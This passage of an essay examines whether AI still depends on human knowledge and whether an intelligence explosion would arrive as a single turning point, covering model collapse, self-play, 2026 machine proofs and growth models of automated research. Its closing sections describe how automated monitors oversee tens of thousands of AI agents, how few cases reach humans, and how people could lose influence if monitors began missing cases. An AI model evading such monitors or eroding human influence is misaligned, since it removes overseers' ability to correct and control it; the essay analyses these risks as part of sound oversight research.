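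Yudkowsky replies that no general rule stops a single system from surpassing what civilisation has achieved. People had studied chess for centuries, and Deep Blue still beat the world champion. He argues that Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is different. He also cites a 1999 game in which Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum with the help of four chess masters. Yudkowsky concludes that human brains combine inefficiently, partly because speech is slow, and that a machine would not need the computing power of a thousand brains to outdo a thousand people.

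Chess is a favourable example for him because everyone in the forum was looking at the same board and had to agree on one move. AI research is much easier to divide among groups. One group can design chips while another collects data and a third runs experiments, and none of them has to understand everything the others know.

It is also hard to say what a machine would have to beat to surpass civilisation, because AI systems already use humanity's mathematics, programming languages and chips, and people use AI systems in turn. Chollet counts those systems as part of civilisation. On his terms, an AI that solves a problem no person could solve adds to what civilisation can do. It surpasses civilisation only if it would get further without people than people would get with its help.

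## Does AI continue to need knowledge made by humans?

Nearly everything a language model first learns comes from human writing, which is why Farrell and colleagues describe large models as a way of passing on what other people know. This could make AI dependent on people in three ways. It may need the books, programs and proofs that people have already written, new text that people would have to keep supplying, or human judgment about which of its outputs are correct. Developers already have copies of most of the existing writing, so AI would depend on living people only if it needed new text or human judgment.

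### Model collapse

For a while, the best evidence that AI needs fresh text was model collapse, in which models get worse as they learn from the output of earlier models. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacements for them, trained the next model on those replacements, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval building by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

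A bell curve shows how variety disappears. Take a curve with variance *σ*², draw *n* numbers from it, and fit a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. The new variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean fits the numbers better than the true one does, so the new variance comes out slightly too small on average:

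expected new variance = (1 − 1/*n*) × *σ*²

If each round draws 100 numbers from the latest curve, the expected variance falls by 1% per round, leaving about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100 rounds. A few runs that stay wide by chance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance removes the bias, but a typical run still shrinks to about 36%, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves less than the original amount. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) credits Shumailov and colleagues, among others, with showing that the variance tends to zero. In a language model, the edges of the curve would be unusual words, rare facts and minority opinions.

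*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the damage mainly to the randomness each round adds, and finds that larger synthetic samples can slow or prevent it. In the bell-curve case, if round *t* drew 100*t*² numbers, the expected variance would never fall below 98% of the original. But the samples would have to keep growing, reaching a million numbers at round 100.

A simpler remedy is to keep the old data. Shumailov and colleagues discarded most of the human text after the first round, but in practice new text is added to the old. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models did not collapse if synthetic data accumulated alongside real data. It also proved that, for a simple linear model, the error grows without limit when each round replaces the data, but stays below π²/6, or about 1.64, times its original size when the data accumulate.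 By round *t* the newest batch is only 1/*t* of the pool, so it adds error in proportion to 1/*t*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6.

Later work is less reassuring. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), which proposes a way to select better training images, cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. It adds that fresh real data in every round may be necessary in the long run. The findings conflict partly because the researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that keeps growing, while Dohmatob and colleagues also include cases where more data stops improving the model. Old human text can therefore keep a model from getting worse, but a developer who has only that text and raw model output may struggle to improve the model further.

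These results mostly concern models that learn from unselected samples of earlier output. Selecting the samples can add information that the model did not have. For example, if a model writes 1,000 proofs and a reliable checker accepts 30 of them, the selection adds information about which proofs are correct.

### Learning without human examples

AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go in three days, shows how far selection can go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it in *Mastering the Game of Go Without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its neural network takes in a board position and gives a probability *p* for each move, along with a value *v*, an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and arrives at its own move probabilities *π*, which are usually better than *p*. The game ends with a result *z*, which is 1 for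 a win and −1 for a loss. Apart from a term that keeps the parameters small, training then reduces

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where the sum runs over the possible moves. The network thus learns to predict both the winner and the choices of the search. A better network makes the search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better choices to learn from.

After playing 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but it played worse.

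People still supplied the rules of Go, including the rule that decided who won each of those games. The hard part of extending the method to other subjects is finding an equally dependable way to judge results.

A computer can check the answer to a programming puzzle by running the program, so a language model can practise on such puzzles without answers written by humans. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) had one model both set the puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to supply whichever one is missing. If a share *s* of the attempts at a puzzle succeed, the model gets a reward of 1 − *s* for having proposed it, or nothing if no attempt succeeds. A puzzle that it solves one time in eight earns 7/8, while one that it always solves earns nothing, so the model learns to set hard puzzles that it can sometimes solve.

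The resulting models did slightly better on average on programming and mathematics tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. The title is a little overstated, because "zero" refers only to the later stage of training. The models had already been pretrained on human text.

Silver and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton generalise from such cases in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI will learn mainly from the results of its own actions, because imitating people can't take it far beyond them. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated about 100 million more. They also argue that relying on human judgment limits what AI can learn. If a person scores a plan before anyone tries it, the system can't learn that a plan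 the person dislikes would have worked. They would rather score plans by measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or the carbon dioxide in the air.

Somebody has to choose those measurements, and Silver and Sutton expect users to help. A person who wants to get fitter might accept heart rate and hours of sleep as a score, then complain when the system pursues the score in a way that makes life miserable. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because winning is the game's only aim.

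### Mathematics in 2026

In June 2025, a shortage of human graders still seemed likely to hold back AI training in mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on long competition proofs: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." The next month, an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and three former winners graded its answers by hand. In February 2026, OpenAI released its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and still called correctness in such problems "hard to establish without expert review".

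Mathematicians can now use Lean for much of this review. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs as code. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier results, but it can't check that the theorem is the one people had in mind. For instance, Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers. If someone mistakenly allowed zero when writing it in Lean, the equation 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would refute that version, and the kernel would correctly accept the disproof even though Fermat's actual theorem is true.

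On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics results from an internal model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. If the results are right, 372 groups from about 4,000 problems is a success rate of about 9%. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

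*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions in 63% of the 372 cases and solutions to special cases in another 27%. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one had spread to the other two, and it revised 14 more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos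 de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He is concerned about the majority that Lean has not checked, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Even a machine-checked result can cause confusion. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The solution took about 88 hours to find and 17 to formalise and verify, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the machine-checked proof, written in Lean, did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code represents a real solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

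The most thorough check so far was of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, declared "full confidence" in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had compared its theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several programs had checked the proof.

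Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, because the human judgment had gone into the short statement, which experts had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The amount of human checking therefore depends on the number of new statements and hardly at all on the length of the proofs. The statement of a famous conjecture is easy to check, but OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of statements, many so specialised that only a few people could say whether the Lean version was right.

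In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independent programs had accepted Anthropic's version, but that no thorough review by human mathematicians was on record.

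### What the proofs owe to earlier mathematics

A correct proof doesn't show whether an AI system could have found it without earlier human work. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge's approach started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument depends on a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude then determined how many the proof needed. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports that Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial, called the result largely a victory for human mathematics because it rests on structures that people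 built.

OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists has a similar history. Physicists use this theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but mathematicians had not shown that it is free of contradictions. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. He sees no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that its solution is "pretty far off". If AI solved it soon, that would be better evidence that AI can advance without human mathematics than any of the 2026 proofs.

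Some AI results also drew on recent human work. OpenAI said that the problems in its August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without proper citation. In those cases, recent human writing seems to have mattered even in mathematics, where results are easiest to check.

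Human mathematicians also build on Stepanov and Balaban, so none of this distinguishes AI from them. A difference would remain if only humans added to the record for their successors, but AI systems may now be starting to do so too. Root.cz reports that many of the November results came from a common framework based on the geometry of tensors. If later models extend that framework, the record they need will be partly machine-made.

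Human understanding has fallen behind AI's proofs. The mathematician James Maynard notes in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody yet fully understands the proof. The five physicists who approved the Yang–Mills result checked that its Lean version addressed the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page argument in ordinary language. This is a loss for people who want to know why a theorem is true, but it doesn't obviously hinder an AI from using the theorem in its next proof.

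### Where checking needs a laboratory

In most sciences, no program can determine whether a hypothesis is true. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews in July with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to produce, while tests remain slow and expensive. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how certain drug-resistant bacteria spread their resistance. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist, a Google DeepMind agent, it returned five possible explanations within two days and ranked his team's unpublished answer first. Penadés could recognise the answer because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Without them, he would have needed some years to test the five explanations.

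Gary Peltz at Stanford made a more direct comparison. He was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and chose two from his own reading and experience. Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate. Five drugs are too few to establish which is better at choosing drugs in general, and Google DeepMind has reason to pick a flattering example. Still, the tests showed that the agent's choices were better in this case.

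*Conjecture Machines* also identifies a kind of human knowledge that pretraining largely misses. Scientists learn through years of practice how to get a cell line to grow or a simulation to run properly, and much of this never reaches a paper or textbook. They have begun to write some of it down for agents in instruction files called skills. With each file that works, agents rely less on asking scientists, but someone must first learn the craft, and it is unclear how much of it people can put into words.

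Automated laboratories could take over some of the experiments, but they are expensive, suit only some fields and are still at an early stage. Even a perfect one would have to wait for cells to grow. The need for experiments makes AI dependent on the physical world more than on people, since robots could meet that need as well as technicians can. This dependence supports the embedded view's claim that intelligence needs a setting, and it would slow the intelligence explosion in any field that relies on experiments.

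### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database of DNA for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked 3,500, then narrowed these to the 20 most promising. One agent found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used method of editing genes.

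Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had studied the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings, but it had given key ones to Anthropic's models while using them for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raised the possibility that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system.

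NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Independent discovery is plausible, since anyone who searches the right DNA sequences could find the same pattern. The coincidence alone can't show whether Anthropic used the work. A more informative test would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first mentioned the system to Claude, but Anthropic had not published the exact prompts an outsider would need.

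The discovery depended on human knowledge whether Mestre or Anthropic is right. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, a model had absorbed recent human knowledge without anyone noticing. Even if Anthropic is right, researchers had already collected the DNA and identified the enzyme. In either case, nobody has established what the system does or whether it can edit genes, and Anthropic's own scientists have carried out the laboratory experiments so far.

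### Which needs have weakened

The need for new human text has weakened most in mathematics and programming, where software can check as many attempts as a model can make. A developer could probably stop collecting human proofs now and still train a model that is better at mathematics. The need remains much stronger when the subject is people. Self-play cannot teach a model how courts are applying a new law or what patients have started to worry about. A model could learn some of this by observing people or asking them, but it would still depend on them for the information.

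Human judgment is now needed much less to check proofs, but it is still needed to decide whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. In biology and medicine, experiments ultimately determine whether a drug works, and people still run most of them. Human judgment is hardest to replace on questions about what people want or would accept, because no measurement can settle those without consulting them.

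Of AI's needs for human knowledge, the need for what people have already written has weakened least. The language models behind the 2026 proofs all learned from human writing first, and nobody has built a system that learned research mathematics without human examples, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. But that writing already exists, and it would survive even if people never added to it. AI's need for it therefore explains where AI's abilities came from much better than it predicts whether AI will keep needing people.

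## Is there a single point at which AI overtakes humans?

AI already needs less human help in mathematics than in biology, where people still have to run the experiments. If this difference lasts, AI will overtake humans in different fields at different times. Many people nevertheless expect a single turning point, though they do not all have the same event in mind.

Some expect the turning point to come when AI reaches a certain level of ability, such as being able to do everything an AI researcher does. Others expect it to come when AI starts improving much faster than it did under human researchers. It could also be the point when humans irreversibly lose influence and could not change course even if they agreed to. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark treats reaching the first of these as something like a point of no return. He writes that if machines automate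 AI research from end to end, "we will cross a Rubicon" into a future that is almost impossible to forecast.

But any of these could happen without the others. Machines might match AI researchers without speeding up progress if the remaining ideas were too hard to find. Progress might speed up while people still did part of the work. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for missing this possibility in a risk report. And people might lose their influence through the small shifts that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, without a sudden change in AI's abilities or the pace of progress.

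### When AI does the research

Whether automated research would speed up progress depends on two opposing forces. Better AI can do more research, but each discovery makes the next one harder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model of these forces that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain innovation in general.

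Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which triples when researchers find a way to train an equally good model with a third of the computing. If *R* is the amount of research effort and *k* is a constant, then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

The exponent *λ* measures the return to research effort. With *λ* = 0.6, doubling the effort makes research only about 1.5 times as fast, for instance because researchers duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, *β*, measures how much harder ideas become to find as *A* grows. With *β* = 0.5, the same effort produces half as much growth once *A* has quadrupled.

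As long as people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it instead, and its research effort rises in proportion to *A*, then *A* takes the place of *R*:

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *A*^(*λ*−*β*)

Progress now speeds up by itself if *λ* is larger than *β*, and slows down if it is smaller. With *λ* = 0.6, each doubling of *A* takes 93% as long as the last if *β* = 0.5, and 111% as long if *β* = 0.75. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take about 7.5 years in the accelerating case and 17 in the slowing one. But the first three take 2.8 and 3.3 years, so people living through them might not notice which case they were in.

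In the accelerating case, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 15 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time. That is much stricter than Good's idea of machines that design better machines. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it is also harder to achieve than such models suggest, because each round of the feedback loop would have to get shorter, with its length falling rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took at least a month, there could be at most twelve rounds a year. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but ability would never become infinite.

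### The slowest step

The model assumes that AI can take over all the research. If it speeds up only part of the work, the rest soon takes up most of the time. Let *p* be the share of the working time that AI affects, and *s* the number of times faster that part becomes. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 80% of a job becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the whole job would be only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web reports a clear example at Anthropic, where Claude now writes code faster than people can review it.

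Bottlenecks also appear inside AI systems. For example, the software that controls how a chip does its calculations might already run at 50% of the best possible efficiency, so AI could at most double its efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up on the parts AI can improve and stalls when other parts limit it.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but it may change. The overall speedup is limited to 5 times when AI can speed up 80% of the work, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. Ord's point about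 the time per round also applies to this result.

Some bottlenecks are also a matter of choice. A company can keep human reviewers and accept slower progress, or remove them and accept more mistakes. The last 20% of the work may therefore stay human because people want to keep control, though competition will put pressure on companies to remove the reviewers.

### Thorstad's objections

Bottlenecks are one of five reasons Thorstad gives for doubting an intelligence explosion. He also thinks the claim needs unusually strong evidence, because it requires growth to continue until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. A 1960 study fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Population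 did grow very fast for a while, but demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make as research proceeds, just as fish get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, while in the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

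Machines would also find new ideas increasingly hard to come by, but there could be far more machines than human researchers. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, even as research productivity fell, because companies kept putting more people and money into the research. Automated research could supply that extra effort without more hiring. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would therefore stop an acceleration only if it outpaced the growth in research effort, which is the comparison between *β* and *λ*.

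He also objects that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the units. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of beating the same opponent. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because the strength of their feedback loop does not depend on the scale they use for ability.

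Thorstad's remaining objection concerns physical limits. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, circuits overheat, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide. Limits like these must end rapid growth eventually, but it could end slightly above human ability or very far above it.

Thorstad is also sceptical of Chalmers's example of Turing. It comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, so it is poor evidence about what happens after many rounds of improvement. The same caution applies to extrapolating from the rapid gains of 2026. Together, his objections make unlimited growth look very unlikely, but they count much less against a short burst that fits several years of progress into one year.

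### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, mainly because people and institutions adapt slowly. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little until the whole factory was redesigned around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI and to spend a growing share of their work controlling it.

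An AI company, though, can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model works, without waiting for hospitals, courts or the rest of society to change. Slow adoption could therefore protect most workplaces from a sudden change without slowing AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for this outcome. The feedback loop they describe requires only that AI have the narrow ability to improve AI algorithms, and they consider an acceleration in narrow abilities more likely in the near term than one across the economy. The acceleration would occur mainly where a computer can check the results, as in software, games and mathematics. AI could then be far ahead of humans in AI research while a nurse's work had hardly changed. It might still affect the nurse if one company used its lead to gain power over everyone else.

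### How strong the feedback is

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) points out that the feedback loop can run through AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers together, and need not be a program that rewrites itself. It also warns that AI's help with research is not yet evidence of sustained improvement with little human direction.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close the whole arrangement is to accelerating by itself. In their model, it does so if

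(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI ability from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is *λ*/*β*. They set it at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources put into research have both grown roughly threefold a year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. This makes the last term about 6.5, so the condition is met if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

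Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. To reach 15% per point, they would have needed to become roughly ten times as productive.

Even 9% is probably too high, because engineers are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and their work is only one part of research, which also needs chips for experiments. But 9% is an average over 16 points, so the recent figure could be higher. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

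Progress may also have to wait for more computing power. Some improved algorithms help large models much more than small ones, so automated researchers could discover methods that become useful only after more data centres are built. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring how much AI is speeding up AI development requires evidence from inside the companies, because public benchmarks can't show it. In September 2026, the company introduced measures that it plans to publish regularly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.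 More than 90% of the work is at least collaborative, meaning AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of the research that Anthropic measured.

The same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Amdahl's law shows how both findings can be true. If the 26% took no time at all and nothing else changed, research would become only 1.35 times as fast. To double its speed, people and AI would also have to get through the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast as before. (The index rates tasks from Anthropic's internal records, while the formula needs shares of working time, so this is only a rough check.)

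Both findings come from a company judging its own work. In the same review of Anthropic's risk report, METR concluded that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence because of its sample size and wording, and because people find such effects hard to estimate.

METR also ran its own test, based on a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and each 1% gain had taken them about 16 hours of work. METR let six AI models continue from an advanced stage of the contest, when people had already found most of the easy improvements. With up to $10,000 each, the models contributed only small ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), by two METR researchers, compares AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest but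 reach only the low branches.

### Agents with an open question

The contestants in the NanoGPT test had a score to improve, but much AI research begins with only a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so their results could not be looked up. Each question went to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 for running the model and extra computing for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers.

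The agents did all the engineering without help, and the research directions they proposed closely resembled those of the original researchers. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the results, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on. They finished with hours left and more than half of the budget for running the model unspent. The human reviewers clearly rejected the papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

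Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness produced much the same result. Two questions are too few for a general conclusion, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have publicly argued that AI will not change the world suddenly, worked on the study. However, the papers' faults were obvious, and the automated reviewers had already found many of them.

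Anthropic's nine agents did much better in April, but their task was to close a performance gap, and they could measure how much of it was left. The main thing the agents in the later study lacked was judgment about which evidence would settle a question and when to start again. If that judgment is the part of AI research left to humans, Amdahl's law suggests that it will increasingly limit progress as everything else gets faster. But newer models may acquire it, so the result is better evidence about mid-2026 than about 2028.

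### A warning from inside the companies

In late September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of machine learning, joined researchers from the leading AI companies in calling on governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among those who signed in a personal capacity. GovAI's summary, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, says that a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, so years of progress might take months or less.

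In the growth model, a sudden increase in researchers would matter even if ideas quickly became harder to find. Going from thousands of researchers to millions multiplies research effort by about 1,000, which with *λ* = 0.6 makes research about 63 times as fast at first. Assume that *β* = 0.75, so that no acceleration can sustain itself, and that the number of automated researchers stays constant after the increase. If algorithmic efficiency had been growing threefold a year, the first month would bring about two years' worth of progress, and the first 14 months about five years' worth. After that, progress would be slower than it was before the increase.

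This calculation assumes that every automated researcher has enough chips for experiments, which is unrealistic. InfoCom reports that Hinton and his co-authors themselves name hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns as possible obstacles. The calculation still shows that whether growth can sustain itself may matter less than it seems. A burst of five years' progress could be enough for one company to get far ahead of its rivals, or for AI to become much more capable before anyone had tested the safeguards.

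Forecasts of when this could happen vary widely. In August 2025, experts in a METR study gave a median probability of 20% that effective computing, which combines better algorithms with more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Skilled general forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. The METR study asked about the pace of growth, while Clark was forecasting a specific ability, so the forecasts conflict less than they appear to.

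### A smooth curve, a kink and a jump

The clearest evidence of a turning point would come from algorithmic efficiency. Suppose it triples every year at first. On a smooth curve, it would keep tripling. With a kink after one year, it would grow faster from then on, for example ninefold a year, which is twice the old pace on a logarithmic scale. With a jump, it would make a single large gain, say tenfold, and then return to tripling every year.

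| Pattern | After 1 year | After 1.5 years | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 3 | 5 | 9 | 27 |
| Kink | 3 | 9 | 27 | 243 |
| Jump | 3, then 30 | 52 | 90 | 270 |

After three years, the kink and the jump produce almost the same result, so only frequent measurements could tell them apart. Current measurements are too rough even to rule out a kink, because published estimates of yearly growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the method, the size of the models and the parts of training covered. Companies have also published little about how much computing they have used to train models since 2024.

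Other data do show a sudden change, but in researchers' use of AI rather than in the speed of research. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of how much AI its median researcher used. Daily spending stayed at around $150 to $165 from June into July, then rose to about $600 by late August. He guesses that researchers had gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's 26% figure could also make a gradual change look abrupt. A task counts as "led" by Claude only when the model can do most of it, so a modest improvement might move many tasks past that threshold at once.

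The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to more than 60% in six months is the closest thing to a sudden jump, but ability may have risen more steadily than the scores. A system that gets each step of a six-step task right half the time will complete the task less than 2% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it 53% of the time. If ability improved steadily, scores on a test made up of such tasks would stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly.

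### A loss of influence

None of these curves measures how much influence people still have. To measure that, researchers would have to ask, for example, whether anyone could stop a training run and whether people understood the agents' work well enough to know when to stop it. People could lose this influence long before AI became self-sufficient, since they might still repair the machines without having any say in how they were used.

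Anthropic's figures give some idea of how little human supervision AI agents now receive. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were running on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those cases reach a person.

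Those figures show that human influence at Anthropic now depends heavily on whether the monitors pick the right 50 cases. They are not evidence that people have lost control, because people can still change the rules or switch the platform off. But if the monitors began to miss important cases, the change would have no clear date, and the supervisors might learn of it after everyone else.

Hinton and his co-authors want governments to act before an acceleration begins. InfoCom reports that they propose auditors inside the companies, mandatory reports on how much research AI does, limits on the pace of progress and the power to halt dangerous experiments. These measures would be most useful against a kink that people had time to notice, and would help against a jump only if governments had already set the limits.

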